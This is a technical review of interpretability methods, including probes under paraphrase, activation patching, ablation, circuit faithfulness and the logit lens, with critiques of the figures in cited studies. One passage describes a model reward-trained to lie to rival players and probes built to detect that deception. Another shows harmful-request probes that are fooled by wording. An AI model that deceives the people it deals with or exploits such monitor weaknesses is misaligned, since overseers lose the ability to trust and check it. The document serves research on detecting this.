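Both probes in this study were refitted on each altered dataset, so training on a different wording cannot explain the decline. Earlier studies had found that truth probes trained on plain statements fail on negated ones, but probes refitted on negated statements did as well on them as on the originals. Haller and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures came from the trained probes, not from the models' representations.

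The decline has two other possible explanations. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. If typos delay the model's processing by a few layers, the information may have been available in a later layer. Some edits may also remove the information needed to judge whether a statement is true. In "Baghdad is the capital of Ira", for example, the last word could be a typo for Iraq or Iran.

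Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a way to allow for lost information. It places each probe score between a floor, the score that simple features of the input already allow, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several simulated studies, a task for which the floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. When the data changed, the probe's R² (the share of variation it explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. As a share of the gap between floor and ceiling, the probe's score rose from 78% to 82%, so the raw score fell because the data contained less information. For misspelt statements, asking people to judge the same text could give a rough ceiling.

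### A near-perfect direction that fails on paraphrases

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports the steepest fall in a frozen-probe test. Zolfaghari trained two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and one on plausible wrong answers. Both versions were trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones, called an adapter. Zolfaghari then trained a linear probe to tell the two versions apart by their activations.

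The probe reached an AUC of 1.000 on four models and 0.9997 on the fifth. Zolfaghari froze the probe's direction and tested it on three kinds of paraphrase, with 106 held-out questions for each. One replaced words with synonyms, one restructured the sentences, and one translated them into another language and back. Every score was between 0.52 and 0.59, only slightly above chance. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends substantially on the surface phrasing of the training questions.

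Other results in the paper make that conclusion doubtful. The same direction scored above 0.99 for four of the five models on MMLU, whose questions differ from TruthfulQA's in wording and subject. A direction tied to the phrasing of TruthfulQA should have failed there too. The amount of rewording also made almost no difference to the scores. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.587 with synonyms, 0.593 with restructured sentences and 0.579 after translation.

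A change of adapters might explain both results. Zolfaghari lost the original computing environment, and the adapters in the paraphrase test may have been trained with different settings from those in the main experiment. The near-perfect scores come from the main experiment, so the two sets of scores may differ in adapter as well as wording. Scoring the original questions with the adapters from the paraphrase test would separate the effect of the adapters from the effect of the wording.

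A control experiment makes this explanation more plausible. Zolfaghari trained two further adapters on random data that had nothing to do with correctness, and a probe could tell the adapters apart with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00, so fine-tuning itself leaves a detectable trace. A probe that partly detected this trace would work on MMLU with the same adapters but could fail with new ones. The trace's direction overlapped little with the correct–incorrect direction, but removing it still increased the probe's prediction error by 4% to 23%.

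### Is the probe or the model at fault?

A frozen probe's failure on new wording may come from the model or from the probe's narrow training set, as with Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's invented words. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto's (2026) experiment in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* can distinguish these causes. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, in four styles. They trained probes for four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 400 textbook-style items, then tested them on the other 100 in every style.

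| Style | Example | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook (training style) | "What is the most frequently encountered etiology of right-sided heart failure?" | 0.775 |
| Patient | "My dad was told he has right-sided heart failure, what usually causes it?" | 0.728 |
| Colloquial | "ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol" | 0.696 |
| Clinical note | "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" | 0.631 |

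The average loss in the three new styles was about 0.09. Mishra and colleagues then trained a second probe on 400 items spread equally over the four styles. It regained 0.061 in the new styles and lost at most 0.03 on textbook wording. The model was the same throughout, so about two thirds of the loss came from the first probe's narrow training set. The rest may come from the model, or from the second probe having only about a hundred training items in each style.

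The size of the loss depends on which facts are tested and how the layer is chosen. When Mishra and colleagues tested the new styles on all the facts, including those the probe had been trained on in textbook form, the loss shrank to 0.053. The main result uses the best-scoring layer for each style. When they instead chose a single layer from textbook results alone, as someone would have to do before seeing the other styles, the loss grew to 0.160.

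Changing the exam reduced the probe's performance more than changing the writing style did. Its AUC fell by 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set from Indian entrance exams. Rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in the style of the training exam didn't help: the AUC was 0.561 before and 0.559 after. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the probe relied partly on how the exam's writers wrote the wrong answers.

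*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence on datasets. Its correctness probes scored only 0.39 to 0.66 when trained on one dataset and tested on another. Training on several datasets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. There was therefore a direction that worked across datasets, but probes trained on a single dataset had not found it.

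### Comparing probes with word counts

If a classifier that uses only the words of the input does as well as a probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the model has computed anything more abstract. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, compared the two for probes that detect harmful requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on requests from the datasets used in training. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short sequences of words, scored between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%.

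Wang and colleagues then used GPT-4o to make the harmful requests harmless while keeping their grammar, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe classified only 20.6% of the harmless versions of one dataset as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased those versions, the figure rose to 96.0%. Both sets of requests were harmless, so the probe was responding to their phrasing. This is a fault in the probe, and the model may still represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests along another direction.

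*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a probe can detect more than wording. Its probes predict whether a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it asks for a change in the world, such as a booking. The comparison classifiers used word counts, sequences of words and characters, or sentence embeddings (vectors that summarise a sentence) from a separate model. The probes and comparison classifiers were trained on the same 1,600 requests.

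A separate test used 220 requests with misleading wording. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the question is how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that live inventory must be checked, but the answer is already in the request. The table gives joint accuracy, the share of requests for which a classifier gets all three properties right. Random guessing would score 12.5%.

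| Classifier | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on four models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Word and character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The probes' lead over the best comparison classifier grew from about 8 points to about 22, so they were using something the other classifiers missed. But they lost about a third of their ordinary accuracy, which suggests that they also relied partly on cues.

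The word-count classifier's low joint accuracy on the misleading requests reflects ordinary mistakes on unfamiliar requests as well as misleading words. Each request was meant to mislead on one property, and a classifier that fully relied on the cue should have scored well below 50% on that property, but the word-count classifier scored 62%. The requests were also new questions rather than paraphrases of old ones, so the test doesn't show whether the probes would give the same output for two wordings of one request.

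### Aliasing

A probe can pass every test on its training wording and still detect the wrong property. This happens when two properties always have the same value in the training data, a problem called aliasing. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect whether a subject is singular or plural, using phrases like the first two in this table.

| Phrase | Number of subject | Number of first noun |
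|---|---|---|
| Training: "The key to the cabinets" | singular | singular |
| Training: "The keys to the cabinet" | plural | plural |
| Paraphrase: "The cabinets' key" | singular | plural |
| Paraphrase: "The cabinet's keys" | plural | singular |

The subject is always the first noun in the training phrases, so labelling them by the subject's number or by the first noun's number gives identical labels and produces the same probe. We cannot tell from scores on such phrases which property the probe detects, but we can from its scores on the paraphrases. A frozen probe would have an AUC of 1 on the paraphrases if it detects the subject's number, and 0 if it detects the first noun's number.

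Refitting the probe on the paraphrases would hide the difference. The first noun is now plural whenever the subject is singular, so a new probe could score 1 by detecting whether the first noun is singular or plural and reversing the answer.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates the problem in a game. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. With an ally, the true value and the required answer are always the same. A probe trained only on ally trials could therefore be detecting either one, and rival trials, where the two differ, are needed to tell which.

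Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by rewarding it for playing this way, until it lied on every rival trial. A truth probe trained on ally trials then had an AUC of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the model still represented the true value. The first probe scored low because it had ranked the rival trials by something closer to the required answer.

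The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two labels may not explain all of the improvement. The prompt also states the secret value, and the probe may only have read a stored copy of it.

Refitting the probe also gave misleading results in this game. Jayabahu gave an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B 14 different instructions for deceiving rivals and trained a new probe on the ally trials for each. The new probes' AUCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some instructions had reversed the model's representation of truth, but a single frozen probe scored at least 0.875 under every instruction. For one instruction, the new and frozen probes were both 100% accurate on ally trials, but on the same rival trials the new probe's AUC was 0.080 and the frozen probe's was 0.986.

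Results from frozen probes can also be misleading. When the model had to work out the secret value by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on the original game and then frozen fell to 0.282, while a refitted probe reached 1.000.

### Controls for paraphrase tests

A paraphrase test should report results from both frozen and refitted probes, since either can mislead on its own, and from a third probe trained on a mixture of wordings. In the table, each probe is tested on rewordings of items that none of the probes were trained on.

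| Frozen | Refitted | Mixed training | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls | holds | holds | The first training set was too narrow or had aliased labels |
| falls | holds | falls | The model represents the property differently in different wordings |
| falls | falls | falls | The information is missing at this layer, or is there in a form the probe can't read |

For these readings to hold, all three probes need the same number of training examples, and the training data must include cases in which the intended property and its likely aliases differ. The researcher should also refit the probes at every layer before concluding that information has disappeared. A word-based classifier trained and tested on the same splits estimates how much of each score comes from vocabulary, and Hewitt and Liang's control tasks check how much the probe could have memorised. Scoring the original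 wording in the same run, with the same model weights, would have resolved the doubt about Zolfaghari's result.

To explain flips, the researcher also has to compare flipped items with items that stayed correct after the same kind of edit. If the probe's score falls equally in both groups, the fall doesn't explain why the model failed in only one. A larger fall on the flipped items would make the representation a more likely cause, though only an intervention on the activations could show that it caused the wrong answers.

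## Replacing and removing activations: what the tests show and how they mislead

The most common intervention is activation patching, in which researchers replace an activation with one from a run on another input and let the rest of the model compute from the new value.

### Three runs

Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model stores the number of the subject in "The key to the cabinets". Patching takes three runs:

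1. In the clean run, she gives the model "The key to the cabinets" and saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, she gives it "The keys to the cabinets" and records the output.
3. In the patched run, she gives it "The keys to the cabinets" again, but overwrites one activation with the saved one, such as the residual stream at the second word after layer 5.

She repeats the third run for every layer and position, which produces a map of where the clean state brings back "is".

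To measure the effect, she uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The logit difference (LD) is the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, scale the effect of a patch by the gap between the first two runs:

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

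If the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run, recovery is (1.5 + 2.0) / (3.0 + 2.0) = 0.7. Recovery is 0 when the patch has no effect and 1 when it fully restores the clean preference.

Probabilities are less suitable for this. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They also warn that logit differences can give a false positive. In the example, a patch that broke the model, leaving it with no preference between "is" and "are", would give a logit difference of 0 and a recovery of 0.4. Checking the two logits separately guards against this.

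Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Here a verb should follow both phrases, so the test will miss any component that detects that a verb comes next. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds components that process the language.

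### Restoring a state and breaking one

In denoising, researchers restore a clean state in a corrupted run to test whether that state is sufficient to bring back the original answer. They can also insert a corrupted state into a clean run, which is called noising. If the answer changes, the clean state was necessary for it.

The two tests can disagree. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that receives input from A and B and determines the answer:

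| How C works | Restore A alone in the corrupted run | Corrupt A alone in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | no effect | answer lost |
| C needs either A or B | answer restored | no effect |

If A and B are both inputs to C, restoring A alone will not reveal its role when C needs both inputs, and corrupting A alone will not reveal it when either input is enough.

Their second toy example shows why a successful restoration is easy to overinterpret. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". Corrupting either the head or the neuron destroys the answer, but only restoring the neuron brings it back, because the neuron's saved value already contains the result of every earlier step, including the head's.

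Restoring an activation near the end of the model often brings back the right answer, because that activation already encodes it. This shows that the model's final steps can still produce the right answer from a good activation, but it doesn't show where the reworded input first caused trouble.

### Removing a component

Ablation removes a component's contribution. *Zero ablation* sets its activation to zero. *Mean ablation* replaces the activation with its average over a set of inputs, and *resampling ablation* replaces it with its value on another input, which is the same operation as noising. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reported that different projects used different methods. It cites the argument that resampling is preferable because zeros and averages are too far from any activation the model produces.

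The methods also remove different information. Zero ablation removes everything the component contributes. Mean and resampling ablation remove what varies across the chosen inputs and keep what is constant. For example, if every input calls for a verb, but some need a singular verb and others a plural one, resampling keeps the information that a verb is needed and removes only the information about number.

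Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that choosing between resampling a connection and setting it to zero can reverse the conclusion about whether it matters. They studied a tiny model that reports what share of the characters so far are x's. A compiler had translated a known program into the model's weights, so they knew how it worked. One of its connections carries only the position of each token. Resampling that connection changes nothing, because position is the same in every input, so the connection looks unnecessary. It looks essential when it is set to zero, since that destroys the position information.

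Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit and concluded that three search algorithms failed to find all of it. The algorithms used resampling or approximated it. When Miller and colleagues also used resampling to define the correct circuit, all three scored perfectly.

### Circuits and faithfulness

To test a circuit, the set of components and connections thought to carry out a behaviour, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define this quantity as

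faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, G is the full model, C is the circuit alone and ∅ is the model with the circuit ablated as well. If m is 3.0 for the full model, −2.0 for the ablated model and 2.5 for the circuit, faithfulness is 4.5 / 5.0 = 0.9.

The score can exceed 1 or fall below 0. It exceeds 1 when a circuit outperforms the full model, which can happen if the circuit leaves out attention heads that consistently make the correct answer less likely. At m(C) = 3.5, for example, the score is 1.1. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem, because a circuit with half the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can appear complete. The score falls below 0 when the circuit does worse than the ablated model. Rai and colleagues found a circuit for addition in Llama 3.1 8B that scored 0.92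 on addition and −0.17 on a task that asks which object is in which box.

The best-studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. It completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the name that appears only once, here "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues, who discovered it, reported that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. (They divided one logit difference by the other, without subtracting a baseline.)

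Miller and colleagues retested the same circuit with small changes to the method. Scores were lower when they used resampling instead of mean ablation, and when they ablated components at every token position instead of only where the circuit doesn't use them. Scores were much higher when they ablated individual connections instead of whole components, with a median well over 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis. Other versions scored below 0%. If the circuit's discoverers had seen these results, they might have been less confident in it or included different connections.

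The choice between connections and components can also have the opposite effect. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits from five models for a sequence-copying task. They tested each circuit with only its selected connections, and again with every outgoing connection of the components involved. Apparent accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second test. A test of a circuit described as a set of connections should therefore keep only those connections.

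### States the model never normally reaches

Interventions can produce activations that no ordinary input would, and the model's response to them may reveal little about how it normally works. Zhang and Nanda measured this by comparing two ways of corrupting the name sentences. They either replaced the repeated name with the other name in the sentence or added random noise to the repeated name's vector.

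GPT-2 small has a few "name mover" heads, which copy an earlier name into the answer. On 500 clean sentences, these heads gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. After the name swap, they did the same with the two names' roles reversed. After the noise, they gave 0.26 to the correct name and 0.21 to the other.

Zhang and Nanda then restored a group of earlier heads that influence the name movers. Recovery was 1.04 after the swap and 0.49 after the noise. A researcher using only noise might have concluded that these heads account for half of the behaviour, when they can account for all of it.

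Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words with similar words that have the same number of tokens. This keeps both inputs natural, but the patched run still combines states from both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a clean state may not fit its corrupted context, and recommends patching unrelated states as a control. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) uses a control of this type, replacing each successful patch with a vector of the same length that points in a random direction. If the random vector worked just as well, the effect would come from the disturbance and not from the information in the patch. Researchers can also patch a single learned direction instead of a whole vector, but this can produce misleading results of its own.

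### Backup components

When researchers disable a name mover head, other heads that are normally inactive replace part of its effect, so the head appears less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which these backup heads restored about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, disabling a head that normally adds 2.0 to the logit difference would reduce the difference by only 0.6, because the backup heads would supply the other 1.4.

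In this example the effect is smaller but still visible. With a perfect backup it would disappear, as in the toy circuit where C needs only A or B, not both. Restoring states in a corrupted run is the better test in that case, because either component can bring back the answer on its own. A researcher who suspects a particular backup can also ablate both components together and check whether the loss exceeds the sum of the two separate losses.

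No single intervention rules out every alternative explanation, so *From Approximation to Emergence* calls for four results together. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, and a simpler replacement for the circuit should preserve it. The effect should also hold on examples not used to find the circuit.

### Averages over many inputs

A circuit can match the model well on average and badly on particular inputs. For the name circuit, Miller and colleagues found that the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit preserved varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The overall percentage also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging first gives 2.0 /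 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%.

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the name circuit's worst failures. They paired each of 1,000 clean sentences with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and compared the outputs of the circuit and the full model for all million pairs. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The mean was 5.15, the 99th percentile 9.25 and the maximum 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, which may mean that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts.

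This test was harsher than the original one because the corrupted sentences could also differ in place and object. The mean of 5.15 is high, so the circuit was a poor match even on typical pairs. A circuit for choosing a later year, as in "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", did better. Its maximum was 5.31, and its top prediction was the same as the model's even in its ten worst cases.

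Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso recommend reporting the maximum and high percentiles as well as the mean. They calculate that with 1,282 random inputs, the 96th percentile of the sample has a 95% chance of being at or above the true 95th percentile.

Flips are failures on single inputs, so averaging across inputs is especially risky. If a model handles 95 of 100 rewordings correctly, a circuit that explains the average may describe only the successes. Researchers need to patch each flipped pair separately, or at least group the inputs before averaging. Rai and colleagues automatically cluster inputs for which the same connections seem to matter. They treat the clusters as hypotheses and check whether each cluster's circuit works on the other clusters' inputs.

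### The gradient shortcut

Patching needs a separate run for every component and input. Testing GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads is easy, but a larger model can have tens of thousands of neurons in each layer. Attribution patching avoids the extra runs by using the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes. One backward pass gives the gradient for every component at once, and the estimated effect of a patch is

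estimate = gradient × change in activation

This method assumes that the model's output changes linearly between the old activation and the new one, and it is often inaccurate. In 2023, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* reported that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in true effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large as those effects.

Attribution patching can also underestimate a component's effect. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, describe a head in GPT-2 small that helps detect repeated names. It ranks 7th by its true effect on the name task but 27th by attribution patching, which makes the effect look 4.4 times smaller than it is. A researcher who kept only the top 20 heads by attribution patching would have left it out.

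Zhang and Wang correct the estimate with the next term of the Taylor series:

corrected estimate = gradient × change + ½ × curvature × change²

Suppose the gradient is 0.5, the change is 2 and the curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes, is 0.6. The simple estimate is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, and the correction adds ½ × 0.6 × 2² = 1.2, for a total of 2.2. The reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the simple estimate, here 1.2. The curvature must be measured for the whole network after the patch. Using only the patched neuron's curvature produced errors of more than 750%.

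The misranked head had a score of 1.32, above the warning threshold of 0.3, and the correction moved the head up to 12th place. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, the warning flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were wrong by that much.

The table shows the average error for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last column gives the error when the correction is applied in five smaller steps.

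| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works well for names in most models, although a single step overshoots in Pythia. It hardly helps with facts. For facts, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch some components exactly and use the errors in those components' estimates to adjust the others (*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*). This reduced the error by 75% to 79% for effects averaged over many factual prompts. On single prompts, the reduction was at most 26% compared with spending the same computing time on exact patches of the highest-ranked components. Explaining a flip requires accurate results for single prompts,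 so the gradient is best used to shortlist components, with exact patching for every component that a conclusion depends on.

### Which positions match in a paraphrase?

When rewording flips a model's answer from right to wrong, the flip can be studied with patching. The original question is the clean input, the reworded question is the corrupted one, and the logit difference compares the right answer with the wrong one the model gave. But patching copies activations from a token position in one input to the matching position in the other, and a paraphrase may have no matching position.

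| Position | Original | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | The |
| 2 | key | cabinets |
| 3 | to | ' |
| 4 | the | key |
| 5 | cabinets | (none) |

Matching by position number would overwrite the state for "cabinets" with the state for "key". Matching by word is better, but the two states for "key" still contain different information because these models process text from left to right. Before reaching "key", the model has processed only "The" in the original, but in the paraphrase it has already processed the mention of the cabinets. A patch could therefore fail because the state doesn't matter, or because later layers couldn't use it where it was inserted.

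The strictest solution is to keep only inputs whose tokens line up. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models respond to real and invented drug names, required all four versions of each prompt to have the same number of tokens, both in the names and overall. It also required a minimum difference in the model's answers, which left 168 sets. Such filtering works for name swaps but would exclude most paraphrases.

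Reordering the same words is an intermediate case, since each word keeps a counterpart but the text before it differs. In *Lost in Reordering*, Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026) reordered whole word groups in Hindi and Malayalam maths questions, which both languages allow. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy in Hindi fell from 76.3% to 61.8% when it reasoned step by step without examples. The team then patched the residual stream between matching positions in the two versions and compared the effects across word categories.

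For prompts with a fixed layout, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses section headings as anchors and maps the positions between them proportionally from one prompt to the other. If a section runs from position 10 to 20 in the first prompt and from 12 to 17 in the second, position 14 in the first is 40% of the way through the section, so it maps to position 14 in the second. This keeps each patch in the right section, but not necessarily on the right word.

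In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) label stretches of text by their role. For example, in sentences about how long something lasted, they label both "war" and "Black Plague" as the subject, even though "Black Plague" is longer. They add up the scores within each stretch so they can combine results from inputs of different lengths.

Ignoring positions distorts the results because a connection that helps at one position and hurts at another can appear to do nothing. Haklay and colleagues found that allowing such cancellation in GPT-2 small changed 17.1% of the connections ranked in the top 1%, while repeating one ranking method on different samples changed 3.9%. But their labels must come in the same order in every input, so the current version can't handle "The key to the cabinets" and "The cabinets' key" together.

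Another option is to patch only the last position, where the model produces its answer in both wordings. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* copies states from any position in a model's written reasoning into the last position of a prompt that asks for the answer directly. Patching only the last position settles where the state should go, but it can't locate a fault at an earlier word. A researcher can check any matching scheme by patching between two paraphrases that the model answers correctly. If those patches lower the logit difference, the matching itself is causing the drop.

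A researcher can also patch within each wording instead of between wordings, for example from "The key to the cabinets" to "The keys to the cabinets", and separately from "The cabinets' key" to "The cabinets' keys". The positions line up within each pair as long as both forms of the noun are single tokens. She can then compare which components carry the subject's number in each wording, although finding different components doesn't by itself prove that the mechanisms differ.

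## Tracing a failed answer through the layers

*Fragile Reasoning* is the most direct attempt to trace flips through a model with the tools described so far. The team took 677 problems from GSM8K, a public set of school maths word problems, and reworded each one. In 341 they replaced the characters' names, and in 336 they changed only the format of the numbers, for example from "60%" to "60 percent". Three open models answered both versions, always choosing the most probable next token. The table shows the share of pairs that flipped.

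| Model | Name swaps | Number formats | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

The Mistral figures are hard to reconcile with other measurements. These rates are shares of all pairs, and a pair can flip only if the model gets the original right, so Mistral must have solved at least 63.1% of the originals in the number-format group and at least 45.1% overall. But Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured an accuracy of only 42.6% for the same version of Mistral on GSM8K, with five worked examples in the prompt, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*.

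A later version, v0.3, scored 59.6% in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026). Even at that accuracy, about three quarters of Mistral's correct answers would have to flip because of a new name or number format. Different prompts, an easier selection of problems, or scoring might each explain part of the gap. For example, if a problem mentions "5 dollars", the model could write "18 dollars" as its final answer, which a strict scoring program would mark wrong. The first thing to check is accuracy on the original problems, which *Fragile Reasoning* doesn't report.

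### The logit lens

A model produces its output after the last layer, but researchers can estimate what it would have predicted earlier. The residual stream is a running sum, so the final vector equals the vector at layer l plus everything the later layers add. The logit lens leaves out the later additions and applies the model's last step straight away:

full model: logits = LayerNorm[hₗ + later additions] · W_U

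logit lens: logits = LayerNorm[hₗ] · W_U

LayerNorm rescales the vector, and the matrix W_U turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The formula printed in *Fragile Reasoning* leaves out LayerNorm, and omitting it can change the probabilities and sometimes their order.

The team derived two measures from the lens. The first divergence layer is the earliest layer at which the most probable token differs between the two versions of a problem. The Cascading Amplification Index (CAI) is the share of later steps at which the gap between the versions widens:

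CAI = (1 / (L − l₀)) Σₗ 1[Δₗ₊₁ > Δₗ], with l running from l₀ to L − 1

Here l₀ is the first divergence layer, L is the last layer, and Δₗ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the two predictions at layer l. For distributions p and q with average m, the JSD is ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m). It is 0 when p and q are identical. The table gives an invented example for a six-layer model.

| Layer | Top token, original | Top token, reworded | JSD |
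|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | the | 0.02 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 15 | 12 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 15 | 12 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 18 | 12 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 18 | 12 | 0.60 |

The first divergence layer is 3. After that the JSD rises, falls and rises again, so the CAI is 2/3. The index does not account for the size of each change. A JSD that rose from 0.200 to 0.203 in three equal steps would score 1, while one that rose from 0.01 to 0.60 and then fell to 0.59 and 0.58 would score 1/3.

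In all three models, flipped pairs diverged earlier on average than the other pairs, at layer 9.1 versus 11.6 in Mistral, 13.0 versus 14.7 in Llama, and 17.2 versus 19.5 in Qwen. Flipped pairs also had a higher CAI, by 0.03 to 0.07. But Qwen's flipped pairs averaged a CAI of only 0.500, which means the gap widened at half of the steps, too few to call a cascade.

Neither measure predicts flips well. The best AUC is 0.679, for the CAI in Mistral. A predictor that uses only whether the edit changed a name or a number format does at least as well in every model. In Mistral, 212 of the 305 flipped pairs (69.5%) had new number formats, compared with 124 of the 372 other pairs (33.3%). This predictor's AUC in Mistral is therefore (1 + 0.695 − 0.333) / 2 = 0.681.

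| Predictor (AUC) | Mistral | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First divergence layer | 0.579 | 0.540 | 0.605 |
| CAI | 0.679 | 0.593 | 0.560 |
| Type of edit alone | 0.681 | 0.614 | 0.631 |

The internal measures may therefore reflect only that a new number format disturbs the text more than a new name does. Calculating the AUC separately for each type of edit would show whether the measures add any information beyond the type of edit.

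Part of the association is also true by definition, because the team focused on the position of the answer token, where a flipped pair must end in two different predictions. In Mistral, the average JSD of flipped pairs was about 1.7 times that of the other pairs at layer 4 and 9.9 times at the last layer. The gap at the last layer largely reflects the difference in answers. The gap at layer 4 is more informative because it appears long before the output.

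The lens is less reliable in early layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in two models its top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. Early layers may store information in a different form from the last layer, so the model's final step may not decode it correctly. Their tuned lens first applies a learned correction, Aₗhₗ + bₗ, which they train separately for each layer to match the model's final output. It gave more accurate and less biased predictions than the original lens, and would be a better basis for identifying the first divergence layer.

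### Three types of failure, one model each

The team then used activation patching on the first 60 flipped problems for each model. They copied in the original problem's states one layer at a time, at the token positions where the two versions differed. This restored the right answer for 43 problems in Llama, 3 in Mistral and none in Qwen.

They also removed the output of one attention or MLP sublayer at a time by setting it to zero. (An attention sublayer is all the attention heads in a layer.) From the two sets of results they defined three types of failure:

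| Type | Share restored by patching | Removal that restores more answers | Only example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localised | above 50% | not used | Llama |
| Distributed | below 10% | attention | Mistral |
| Entangled | below 10% | MLP | Qwen |

Each failure type is based on a single model, so the data cannot show whether its features belong to the type or only to that model. The definitions also classify whole models, although one model could have localised failures on some problems and distributed failures on others.

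The distinction between distributed and entangled rests on especially small differences. In Mistral, removing attention restored 27 answers and removing an MLP restored 21. In Qwen, the figures were 24 and 29. Differences of five or six problems out of 60 could easily be chance. Qwen's higher MLP figure also comes almost entirely from name swaps, where an average of 2.33 MLP removals and 0.93 attention removals worked per problem. For number formats, the averages were 2.09 and 2.02. These figures and the overall averages imply that only about 15 of the 60 problems were name swaps.

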